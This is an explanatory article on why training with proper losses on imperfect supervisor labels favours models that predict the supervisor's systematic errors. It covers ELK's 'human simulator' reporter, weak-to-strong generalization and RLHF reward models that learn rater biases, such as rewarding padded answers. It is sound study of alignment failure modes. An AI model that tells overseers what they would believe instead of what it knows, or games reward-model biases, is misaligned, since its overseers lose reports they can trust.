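# Why training on a supervisor's labels rewards predicting the supervisor

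## Labels, truth and the two things a student could learn

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, a developer collects examples, attaches to each one the answer the program should give, and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match. The attached answers may come from a paid annotator, a doctor, a crowd of website users or another program. None of these sources is always right, so the program learns from a mixture of correct answers and mistakes. Researchers in machine learning and in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend) disagree about what it learns from this mixture. Some expect it to learn the subject without picking up most of the mistakes. Others expect it, at least if it is capable enough, to learn to predict whoever supplied the answers, including their mistakes.

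### Supervised training in outline

In a *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain the procedure with a system that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. Each photograph is an input, and its category is the label. The system gives each photograph one score per category, and before training those scores are useless. A formula called the loss compares the scores with the label. It gives a small number when the labelled category scores well above the others and a large number when another category does. The average loss over all the training examples measures how badly the system fits them.

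Training lowers that average by adjusting the system's weights, numbers that LeCun and colleagues compare to knobs. A typical deep-learning system of 2015 had hundreds of millions of them. For each weight, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. People usually picture this as walking downhill on a landscape where each spot is one setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the average loss. In practice, each step uses only a few examples, so the slope is a rough estimate, and the steps continue until the average loss stops falling. Developers then check the system on a test set of examples not used in training, because they want good answers on new inputs.

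The loss is computed from the system's output and the label, so the correct answer affects the weights only through labels that happen to be correct. A test set has the same problem if its labels come from the same source as the training labels. A high test score then shows that the system agrees with the source on new examples, but both can be wrong about them.

### Truth, label and output

Suppose an amateur forager goes through several thousand photographs of mushrooms sliced in half and marks each mushroom as edible or poisonous. A developer then trains an image classifier on the marked photographs. Each photograph now has three distinct answers: the ground truth is whether the mushroom would poison someone who ate it, the label is what the forager wrote down, and the output is what the classifier returns. The forager is the supervisor, the person or model whose labels a developer uses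 for training, and the classifier is the student, the model that learns from those labels.

The forager is good at this, but he makes one consistent mistake. A young death cap, before it opens, is a white ball that looks much like an edible puffball. When sliced, the death cap shows the outline of a cap and gills, while a young puffball is plain white all the way through. The forager never learned this, so he marks every white ball edible. He also sometimes hits the wrong key.

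Two different functions from photographs to answers would fit most of the forager's labels. The truth-tracking student follows the ground truth even where the supervisor is wrong. It goes by the outline inside the white ball and answers "poisonous" for the death cap, whatever the forager wrote. The supervisor model predicts the label the supervisor would give, errors included, so it answers "edible" for every white ball.

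| Photograph | Ground truth | Forager's label | Truth-tracking student | Supervisor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly agaric, red with white spots | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous |
| Young puffball | edible | edible | edible | edible |
| Young death cap | poisonous | edible | poisonous | edible |
| Chanterelle, forager hits the wrong key | edible | poisonous | edible | edible |

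The last two columns differ in a single row, the one with the death cap. Wherever the forager is right, the two functions give the same answer, so a photograph with a correct label fits both equally well and cannot tell a developer which of them the classifier has become. (This is exact for single answers. A supervisor model that gives probabilities would also allow a small chance of a wrong key on every photograph.)

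A supervisor model is defined only by its answers, so it need not contain anything that resembles a forager. On these photographs, a crude rule that treats white balls as edible and ignores the cut surface reproduces the forager's mistake as faithfully as a detailed simulation of his habits would, so it is equally a model of him.

### Two kinds of mistake

The death cap and the wrong key also show why the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to what a student will learn from them. Metrologists have long separated the two kinds of mistake. The international vocabulary of metrology, which the JCGM (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology) maintains, defines systematic error as the part of a measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. If the forager labelled the whole collection five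 times, his slips of the finger would land on different photographs each time, but he would label the death caps edible every time.

For a student, a systematic error is a supervisor error that the student could predict from the input, and a random error is one that nothing in the input predicts. This definition usually agrees with the earlier one, but not always. Suppose the forager gets tired after nine in the evening and starts pressing keys more or less at random. Somebody with his timesheet could predict when his work gets worse. But the classifier receives photographs without timestamps, and nobody could pick out the evening's errors from the photographs alone, so they are random for the purposes of training. If the developer adds the time of day to the input, a student can learn that the forager's labels get worse after nine.

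This is why the chanterelle in the table does not distinguish the two functions. The forager labelled it wrongly, but no feature of the photograph predicts the mistake, so the best single guess at his label for a chanterelle is still "edible". A student that tracks the truth and one that models the supervisor give different answers only where the supervisor makes a predictable error.

### The same pair in AI alignment

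Writers on AI alignment use other names for the two functions. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI system that does a job, such as making money for its owner, and also answers questions about what is going on in the world. The developer trains the answers on questions that people can reliably answer themselves, hoping that the system learns to answer honestly to the best of its ability, which the post calls the intended policy. The system might instead learn to predict how a person would answer. This is one form of the instrumental policy, the post's wider term for gaming whatever loss the developer picks. Both policies can do well in training, but they give different answers once the owner asks something that no person could have answered alone, which is where the system would be most useful.

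Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening, and is trained on answers people gave after studying the videos and the actions. The reporter could become a "direct translator", which puts what the predicting part has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person with the same video and actions would conclude and gives that as its answer.

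The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares how the two reporters answer when asked whether the diamond is on its pedestal. When the diamond is there and the camera shows it, both answer yes. When the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the human simulator answers yes and the direct translator answers no. The video is identical in both cases, so a person who relies on it has no way to label them differently.

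If the people who answer the training questions never make a mistake, both reporters fit every answer, so the data can't determine which one the developer gets. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for lay readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip. The rest of the argument deals with labels that contain mistakes, which the two reporters no longer fit equally well.

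A direct translator can report only what the model has worked out. Friedl and colleagues (2026) formalize the vault problem with causal diagrams and similarly define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world, though those beliefs may be false. A truth-tracking student is also limited, by what its inputs show. If the forager had photographed whole mushrooms instead of sliced ones, the young death cap and the puffball might have looked the same, and no classifier could have told them apart, however well trained.

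### Where the question arises in practice

Chatbots are the most familiar case. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes the standard way of training assistants at the time. People compare several responses to the same query, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the results. Developers then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

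The ground truth depends on what the developer wants the reward model to do. If the aim is to predict which response raters will prefer, their choice is the ground truth and cannot be wrong. Usually the aim is to identify the better response, the one that follows the instructions and gets its facts right, and raters can make systematic errors about that. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 article on learning human values by asking people questions, lists limited knowledge, limited reasoning ability and various cognitive and ethical biases, and predicts that the way questions are asked will interact with those biases. For example, suppose raters tend to favor the longer of two answers regardless of merit. Length is visible in the input, so the error is systematic and a reward model could learn it. An assistant trained against that reward model would then be rewarded for padding its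 answers.

Burns and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a future assistant might write a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters would be unable to judge reliably whether the code is safe or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. Nobody can yet test this case with human supervisors, so they propose replacing the human with a small language model. The small model learns a task from ground-truth labels and then labels a fresh set of examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. A separate copy of the larger model trains on the ground truth, to show how well it can do with good supervision.

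Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger student, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares a student trained on the supervisor's labels with a copy trained on ground truth. It is the share of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the copy that the student closes. A student that predicted the supervisor perfectly would repeat all of its answers, match its accuracy exactly and have a PGR of zero. A student that did as well as the copy would have a PGR of one. Values in between are harder to interpret because PGR measures only accuracy, not where the errors came from. The student may have copied half of the supervisor's systematic errors, or it may have dropped them all and made new errors of its own.

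A weak model's errors usually depend on the example, as Burns and colleagues point out, which makes them harder to deal with than noise spread evenly over the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that weak supervisors, and the data they label, often carry systematic biases tied to demographic factors or to how the data was collected. Researchers have also applied weak-to-strong training to reward modelling. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a strong reward model that learns from a weaker model's outputs, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects among imperfect labels to train models that score each step of reasoning in biology.

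Burns and colleagues give reasons to expect either of two outcomes when a strong student is trained on a weak supervisor's labels. The student could imitate the supervisor, errors included, because the training rewards that. But a large model has learned a great deal before it sees any weak labels, possibly including how to do the task well. If it has, the labels only have to bring out that ability. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes weak-to-strong generalization as both counter-intuitive and common. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the surprise to the training, which explicitly fits the strong model to the weak model's labels yet produces something other than plain imitation.

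This raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is mathematical. When the labels contain systematic errors, which has the lower expected loss, a student that tracks the truth or one that predicts the supervisor? The second is about training in practice, where the number of labels and the size of the student are limited and developers choose when to stop. Does training reach the function with the lowest loss, or does it stop somewhere else, perhaps closer to the truth?

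## Why the best fit to the labels is a model of the supervisor

When labels contain systematic errors, a student that predicts the supervisor has a lower expected loss than a student that tracks the truth. The proof is short and belongs to the theory of scoring rules, which began with the problem of how to score weather forecasters and other experts so that they do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how statisticians developed the theory during the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology. The same mathematics applies to supervised learning, where the event being forecast is the supervisor's label.

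### Log loss at a single input

Classifiers and language models usually train on log loss, also called cross-entropy. The student gives a probability to every possible label, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label the supervisor wrote. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 nats if the student gave that label a probability of 100%, 0.693 nats if it gave 50%, and 4.6 nats if it gave 1%.

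Take one input, say a photograph of a white ball, and imagine that the supervisor labels it over and over. Let p(y) be the share of times he answers with label y, and q(y) the probability that the student gives to y. The student's expected loss at this input is −Σ p(y) log q(y), where the sum runs over all the labels. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits it in two:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

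The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the supervisor is at this input. The entropy doesn't contain q, so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the label distribution to the student's forecast.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z is 1. If we set z to q(y)/p(y), multiply by p(y) and sum over the labels that the supervisor sometimes gives, the left side becomes minus the divergence and the right side becomes the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's. Over these labels the q's sum to at most 1 and the p's sum to 1, so the right side is at most zero. The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only when q(y) equals p(y) for every label.

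Each input therefore has exactly one best forecast, P(supervisor's label | input). The expected loss over the training distribution is the average of the losses at each input, weighted by how often each input occurs. A student that can choose its output separately at each input minimizes this average by minimizing the loss at every input.

This calculation doesn't use the ground truth. If the supervisor is always right, p puts all its weight on the correct answer, and so does the forecast with the lowest expected loss. For a young death cap, the forager's p puts nearly all its weight on "edible" and the rest on labels he enters by hitting the wrong key. The forecast with the lowest expected loss does the same.

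Statisticians call log loss a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by announcing anything other than what she believes, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a worse expected score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents the same idea as a game in which a player quotes a probability distribution, observes the outcome, and receives a penalty that depends on both. A proper rule encourages the player to quote the distribution she believes.

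In supervised training, the supervisor takes Nature's role of supplying the outcome. The student is scored against the label, so the theorem guarantees honesty about the label. The difference between the label and the truth hardly matters for a weather forecaster, who is scored on whether it actually rains.

In his 1971 paper on eliciting probabilities, one of the foundations of the theory, the statistician Leonard Savage saw that the method depends on somebody eventually checking the event. Sono (2006) quotes his example in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper's last section. An oil company wants a geologist's opinion of a well. If the company will drill regardless, it can pay the geologist by a scoring rule. If it drills only when he is hopeful, it never tests the sites he advises against, so it can't score his opinions of them. Similarly, a developer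 with an imperfect supervisor has no record of the ground truth, so he scores the student on the supervisor's labels.

### The other common losses

Squared loss, like log loss, rewards predicting the supervisor. It is the squared difference between the student's output and the label, and developers often use it when labels are numbers. Its expected value at an input is the variance of the labels, which the student can't affect, plus the squared distance from the student's output to the mean label. The best output is therefore the mean label. Suppose an appraiser's valuations vary randomly around the right price, except that he adds an extra 20,000 for every house with a swimming pool. The random errors cancel in the mean but the extra 20,000 remains, so the student with the lowest expected loss overvalues every house with a pool by 20,000.

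Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, extended this result to all Bregman losses, showing that the mean label is the best prediction under each of them. A Bregman loss is the gap between a convex curve (one that bends upward) and a straight line that touches it. Squared loss is the best-known example. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, any loss for which the mean is always the best constant prediction is a Bregman loss. When the labels are yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, the mean label is the share of yeses, which is the best prediction under both squared loss and log loss.

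Under zero-one loss, the student gives one answer for each input and loses a point whenever it differs from the label. Its expected loss is the share of labels that differ from its answer, so the best answer is the supervisor's most common label for that input. That label is correct when the supervisor gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. People who expect the supervisor's errors to average out rely on this.

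Zero-one loss constrains the forecast less than the other losses do. *Bregman Divergence Bounds* (2018) illustrates this with a rain forecaster whose loss depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. On a dry day, forecasts of 51% and 99% count as the same mistake. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, the loss is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest forecast is only one of the best forecasts. Gradient descent can't use zero-one loss directly, because small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged and so give no direction to move in. Developers usually train on log loss and report zero-one loss afterwards as accuracy.

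For a yes-or-no label, a graph of expected loss against the true frequency of "yes" helps explain why such different formulas agree. Any fixed forecast makes a straight line, since its expected loss is a weighted average of its losses on a yes and on a no. The lowest expected loss that any forecast can reach at each frequency forms an arch underneath these lines. For log loss the arch curves everywhere, so the line for a 78% forecast touches it only where the true frequency is 78%. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from technical conditions, the strictly proper rules are exactly the ones whose arch curves everywhere. (They treat scores as rewards, so their curve bends the other way.) For zero-one loss the arch has two straight sides, and every forecast above 50% lies along the same side, so all of these forecasts have the same expected loss.

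Replacing one strictly proper loss with another therefore doesn't help the developer, because the best fit is still a model of the supervisor. Savage remarked that an ideal subject responds to all proper rules in the same way. An improper loss doesn't help much either. Under a linear score, which rewards the student with the probability it gave to the observed label, the best strategy is to claim certainty about the supervisor's most common label. If a loss depends only on the output and the label, its expected value at an input depends only on the output and the distribution of labels there. Two supervisors who label an input in the same proportions therefore produce the same optimum, even if one is right and the other wrong. To recover the truth, the developer needs something else, such as knowledge of where the supervisor errs.

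Reward models for chatbots are also trained with log loss. The reward model scores two responses to the same query, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−d) converts the difference d between the scores into a probability that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Log loss then applies to the rater's actual choice. The best d reproduces the rater's preference probability, so it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27 and the best reward model scores the longer answer one point higher. If they prefer a long answer with a factual error to a short correct one 60% of the time, the best reward model scores the answer with the error 0.4 points higher.

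But one score per response can't represent every pattern of preference. If raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences, and the scores with the lowest loss are the ones that come closest.

### A grader who misreads long proofs

A numerical example helps show how strongly the loss favours the supervisor model. Suppose a grader marks mathematical proofs as valid or invalid, and a developer trains a student on his marks. Short proofs make up 80% of the set, and the grader is right about 90% of them. The other 20% are long, and he is right about only 30% of those, which is worse than chance, so tiredness alone can't be the cause. Perhaps he judges long proofs by how smoothly they read, and the flawed ones read smoothly because they skip the hard steps.

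To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half the proofs of each length are valid and that the grader errs equally often on valid and invalid ones. The student can tell how long a proof is and whether it is really valid, but nothing else that would help it predict the mark.

The grader is right on 90% of the short proofs and 30% of the long ones, which contribute 72 and 6 percentage points to its overall accuracy of 78%.

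The supervisor model predicts the grader's marks as well as these two facts allow. For a short proof, it assigns a 90% probability to the grader giving the true verdict. For a long proof, it assigns 30% to the true verdict and 70% to the false one. Its divergence from the label distribution is zero everywhere, so its loss equals the entropy of the labels, which is 0.325 nats on a short proof and 0.611 on a long one. Short proofs count four times as much as long ones, so the average loss is 0.382 nats.

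When the developer asks this student for a single answer, it gives the grader's most likely mark. Its answers match 90% of his marks on short proofs and 70% on long ones, or 86% overall. They are correct on every short proof and wrong on every long one, so the student is right 80% of the time.

The student's 80% accuracy is better than the grader's own 78%, even though the student only predicts the grader. On short proofs, the student gains 8 points because its single answer leaves out his unpredictable slips. On long proofs, it loses the 6 points he earned by occasionally departing from his usual mistake. A copy of the student trained on the true verdicts would be right every time, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 2 points out of a possible 22, or about 0.09. A student can therefore copy every systematic error its supervisor makes and still have a small positive PGR.

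A truth-teller is a student that always favours the true verdict, with the same confidence each time. It is right 100% of the time but agrees with only 78% of the marks, because the grader gives the true verdict 78% of the time. The best constant confidence is also 78%, for the same reason, and it gives an average loss of 0.527 nats per proof. Higher confidence increases the loss. At 99%, the truth-teller would lose an average of 1.021 nats per proof, more than the 0.693 it would lose by assigning 50% to each verdict.

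| Student | Chance it gives that the mark is true: short / long | Average loss (nats) | Agrees with the mark | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor model | 90% / 30% | 0.382 | 86% | 80% |
| Truth-teller, 78% confident | 78% / 78% | 0.527 | 78% | 100% |
| Truth-teller, 99% confident | 99% / 99% | 1.021 | 78% | 100% |
| Truth-teller that hedges on long proofs | 90% / 51% | 0.400 | 78% | 100% |

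The supervisor model beats the 78% truth-teller by 0.145 nats. Both make full use of the true verdict, but the supervisor model also uses the proof's length, which helps only because it shows where the grader tends to go wrong. The 0.145 nats is the mutual information between a proof's length and whether the grader marked it correctly, which is the amount by which learning the length reduces uncertainty about whether he was right. About 0.040 of it comes from the short proofs, where 78% understates his accuracy, and 0.105 from the long ones, where 78% greatly overstates it.

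The student in the last row of the table accounts for the grader's trouble with long proofs but still puts the true verdict slightly ahead, at 51%. Its top answer is right for every proof, and its loss is only 0.018 nats higher than the supervisor model's. So seven eighths of the 0.145 nats comes from misjudging the grader's reliability, and only one eighth from never favouring a false verdict. These shares depend on how bad the grader is. If he were right about only 5% of the long proofs, the same 51% prediction would add about 0.10 nats. Still, the loss can favour a student that accounts for its supervisor's weaknesses without putting much pressure on it to repeat them as its top answer.

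The student also has to be able to check proofs to predict this grader. If it saw only a proof's length, it could do no better than chance, since half the proofs of each length are valid and the grader marks half of each length valid. Knowing the true verdict reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.527, and knowing the length as well reduces it to 0.382.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The theorem is about expected loss, which is an average over the whole distribution of inputs and labels, but training reduces the average loss over the labels the developer has. Gneiting and Raftery point out that fitting a model with a strictly proper rule leads to the true parameters as the number of observations goes to infinity. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) cautions that when the number of observations is finite, the sample can affect how efficiently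 a given rule approaches those parameters.

On a finite set of labelled examples, the function with the lowest loss may be a lookup table rather than a supervisor model or a truth-tracking student. If each proof appears once, a student that memorizes the marks can give each mark a probability of 100%, even the grader's random slips, and so have zero loss. On new proofs, no student with the same information can average less than 0.382 nats, so a training loss well below that over a large set of proofs would be a sign of memorization. How many labels it takes before the supervisor model overtakes the truth-teller depends on how strongly the learner favours the truth to begin with.

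The student must also be able to express the optimum, and training must find it. If a student could check proofs but couldn't use their length, the best function it could learn would be the 78% truth-teller in the table, not the supervisor model. Even when the student has the capacity, the theorem identifies only the function with the lowest loss, and other functions may have nearly the same loss. If one proof in a thousand were long instead of one in five, a truth-teller with the best constant confidence would have a loss only about 0.001 nats higher than the supervisor model's. Sono quotes Savage on a similar problem with human forecasters. If little money depends on whether a game ends in a tie, a forecaster has little reason to think hard about the probability of a tie, even under a proper scoring rule.

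Inputs that never occur in training have no weight in the average. Suppose the developer had collected marks only for short proofs. The supervisor model and a truth-teller with 90% confidence would then give identical forecasts on every training example, so their losses would be identical too. They would disagree on the first long proof, and the theorem would not favour either. The same is true of the million lines of code that Burns and colleagues worry about, if the training set contains only programs that people could check. The student's behaviour on such inputs depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to learn one function rather than another that fits the data equally well.

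The theorem also determines only the student's outputs, not how it computes them. A student could simulate the grader, or it could check each proof, work out the true verdict, and then use the proof's length to adjust its answer for the grader's errors. Either method is optimal. Predicting the grader's mistakes is therefore no evidence that a student hasn't worked out the true verdict.

In the grading example, anyone who knew about the long proofs could always recover the truth by reversing the student's answers on them. Savage called an expert like this a "perfect fool", one who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. A client who knows how to read him can learn as much from him as from an omniscient adviser. But the developer usually doesn't know which answers to reverse, since if he did, he could have corrected the labels.

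Finally, the optimum includes only systematic errors, and which errors are systematic depends on what the student can see. If the student can't see the length of the proofs, its best forecast for every proof is that the grader gives the true verdict with a probability of 78%. The truth-teller and the supervisor model are then the same, and a student with the lowest possible loss is right every time. If the student can see the length, the best student's accuracy drops to 80%. If it could also judge how smoothly a proof reads, it could predict more of the grader's mistakes, including some on short proofs that had looked random. A more perceptive student may be better at finding the truth, but it can also predict more of its supervisor's errors.

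## How many labels outweigh a prior in favour of the truth

In the proof-grading example, the supervisor model's advantage over the best truth-teller averages 0.145 nats per proof over unlimited labels. A real student has a limited number of labels and may start with a strong prior in favour of the truth. Bayes' rule gives the number of labels needed to outweigh that prior.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about how the grader marks proofs. Under the truth hypothesis, each mark has a 78% chance of matching the true verdict, whatever the proof's length. Under the supervisor hypothesis, the chance is 90% for a short proof and 30% for a long one. As before, the learner can see how long each proof is and whether it is valid.

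### Adding up the evidence

Before it sees any marks, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability. Each mark then multiplies the odds between them by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that mark under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. With S for the supervisor hypothesis, T for the truth hypothesis, x for a proof and y for its mark:

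log [P(S | marks) / P(T | marks)] = log [P(S) / P(T)] + Σ log [P(y | x, S) / P(y | x, T)]

There are only four kinds of mark in the example, so the whole sum fits in a small table.

| Mark | Share of all marks | Probability under S | Probability under T | Change in log odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proof, correct mark | 72% | 90% | 78% | +0.143 |
| Short proof, wrong mark | 8% | 10% | 22% | −0.788 |
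| Long proof, correct mark | 6% | 30% | 78% | −0.956 |
| Long proof, wrong mark | 14% | 70% | 22% | +1.157 |

Weighting each change by its share gives an average drift of 0.145 nats per mark towards the supervisor hypothesis. This equals the loss gap because each log likelihood ratio is the truth hypothesis's log loss on that mark minus the supervisor hypothesis's. The expected drift between any two hypotheses is therefore the difference between their expected losses.

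### Using up 1,000 bits

Suppose the prior favours the truth by 1,000 bits, or odds of 2^1000 to one, which is more than 10^300 to one. Each mark multiplies the odds, so the evidence measured in nats adds up. A thousand bits is 693 nats, and at an average of 0.145 nats per mark the learner reaches even odds after about 4,800 marks. Chance variation in the marks usually shifts this number by no more than about 500 either way.

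The number of marks needed is proportional to the prior advantage, so each extra bit in favour of the truth takes about 4.8 more marks to outweigh. The number also depends on how well the truth hypothesis describes the grader's overall reliability. If it put his accuracy at 99%, only about 1,100 marks would be needed to outweigh the 1,000 bits. Having to estimate the reliabilities from the data makes little difference. The supervisor hypothesis has one more number to fit, which by the usual approximation gives it a penalty of about 4 nats, and about 30 more marks make up for that.

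The odds also shift suddenly, taking on average only 64 marks to go from 100 to one against the supervisor hypothesis to 100 to one in favour. A developer who tested this learner after 4,000 marks would find that it predicted the truth, and could not tell from its forecasts that another thousand marks would make it predict the supervisor instead.

If only one proof in a thousand is long and the truth hypothesis again uses the best constant, the drift is only about 0.001 nats per mark. Outweighing the same 1,000-bit prior then takes about 670,000 marks, but only about 670 of those are on long proofs, compared with about 960 in the original case. Whether the labels outweigh the prior depends mainly on how many of them are on cases where the two hypotheses make clearly different predictions, so the size of the whole data set is a poor guide.

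If the training labels contain no errors, the drift is zero. Suppose every proof in the set is easy enough for the grader to mark correctly, and under the truth hypothesis he is 100% reliable. Each training mark then has a probability of 100% under both the truth hypothesis and a supervisor hypothesis in which he errs only on harder proofs. Every likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and after ten million marks the odds are still 2^1000 to one. The same happens if the grader makes only random errors at a constant rate.

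When the people answering the training questions never make a mistake, the two reporters in the diamond vault example fit the labels equally well, so the labels don't change the prior between them. A developer can therefore preserve a prior in favour of the truth by leaving out the inputs on which the supervisor errs predictably. Leaving them out would equally preserve a prior in favour of the supervisor model.

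### When no hypothesis is exactly right

The calculation so far assumed that the learner's supervisor hypothesis described the grader perfectly. Suppose the learner has a cruder hypothesis, in which the grader guesses on long proofs and is right 50% of the time, rather than the actual 30%. This hypothesis is wrong, but its expected loss is 0.399 nats per mark, against 0.527 for the truth hypothesis. It becomes the more probable of the two after about 5,400 marks.

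The supervisor hypothesis can lose to the truth hypothesis if it describes the grader badly enough. If it predicts that he gets 99% of long proofs wrong, when he actually gets 30% right, it assigns so little probability to his correct labels that its expected loss is about 0.011 nats higher than the truth hypothesis's. More labels would then make the learner more confident in the truth hypothesis. But this happens only because the description of the grader is inaccurate, and it would stop if the learner also considered the hypothesis that he guesses.

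Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them matches the process that produced the data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite set, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the observations as the data grow. This holds if one hypothesis is uniquely closest and the prior gives every hypothesis some probability. Here the observations are marks, so the true distribution is how the grader actually marks. A hypothesis can be right about the validity of every proof and still be far from that distribution.

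Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version of this result for infinite collections of hypotheses. The prior must put enough probability near the points of smallest divergence, and the collection must not be too complex. As in the drift calculation, the likelihood is largest near those points when there is enough data, so most of the posterior probability is near them.

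In one of their examples, a Bayesian who fits a curve to noisy numbers can still recover the right curve despite wrongly assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. So a mistaken account of the supervisor's random errors can be harmless. But the recovered curve is the average label at each input, which still includes systematic errors such as the appraiser's extra 20,000 for a pool.

The posterior may never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and that it may never converge to a fixed distribution over them. For example, if a learner's only hypotheses about a fair coin are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, both are equally far from the truth. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by 0.405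 nats with equal probability. After 10,000 tosses the log odds will typically be tens of nats from zero, so the learner will be nearly certain of one false hypothesis. Given enough further tosses, it will become nearly certain of the other. A learner whose truth and supervisor hypotheses fitted the labels equally badly would switch between them in the same way.

### The same calculation in bits

The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression and gives the same count. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the proofs, and Alice wants to send Bob the grader's marks in as few bits as possible. She can first send a hypothesis, then the marks in a code based on it, where a mark that the hypothesis gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the rule of choosing the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H),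 the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data encoded with its help.

Encoding each mark takes an average of 0.760 bits under the truth hypothesis and 0.551 bits under the supervisor hypothesis, but the supervisor hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits to describe. For 2,000 proofs, the truth hypothesis gives the shorter total code, at about 1,520 bits against 2,103. For 10,000 proofs, the supervisor hypothesis does, at about 6,515 bits against 7,602. The totals are equal at about 4,800 proofs, as before.

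The agreement is exact because a code length is a negative log probability. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025), the length of a hypothesis is minus the log of its prior probability, so the hypothesis with the shortest total code length has the highest posterior probability. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that parameters that take more bits to describe must reduce the code length of the data by a correspondingly larger amount.

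If a prior measures a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that computes it, the prior depends on the programming language. But a classic theorem, which Shaw and colleagues build on, limits the difference in length between any two general-purpose languages to a constant that is the same for every hypothesis. Changing the language could change the 1,000 bits, or even reverse their sign, but it can't change the 0.21 bits that the supervisor hypothesis saves on every mark. With enough marks, the supervisor code is therefore shorter in any such language.

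Alice doesn't have to send the hypothesis explicitly. In the prequential code that Yang and colleagues study, she and Bob run identical learners, and she encodes each new batch of marks using what the learners have inferred from the earlier ones. The learners predict poorly at first, so the early marks take extra bits to encode, and these replace the bits that would have described the hypothesis. For the two-hypothesis learner, each of the first 4,800 marks takes about 0.21 extra bits, which adds up to the same 1,000 bits.

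### Is gradient descent Bayesian?

A neural network in training has a single setting of its weights, which gradient descent adjusts, rather than a list of hypotheses with odds on each. To apply the Bayesian argument, researchers usually take the prior to be the distribution of random weights from which training starts. A 1,000-bit advantage for the truth would then mean that random weights are 2^1000 times as likely to produce a student that tracks the truth as one that models the supervisor.

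Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the chance of drawing random weights that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. The gap between a truth-tracking student and a supervisor model could be a tiny fraction of that and still be much larger than 1,000 bits. At the rate in the grading example, a gap of one ten-thousandth of the Pythia figure would take about 570,000 marks to outweigh.

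Researchers disagree about whether training weighs that prior against the labels as Bayes' rule would. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared a function's Bayesian posterior probability with how often that function is reached by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. The two correlated strongly, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

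Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, modelled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In their model, the long-run distribution of weights is a Bayesian posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region. In a test with many small networks on an artificial data set, the adjusted distribution almost matched an approximate posterior. But they chose the scale of the adjustment by seeing which value fitted well. The theory also assumes that training reaches a steady state, and it doesn't fully cover Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

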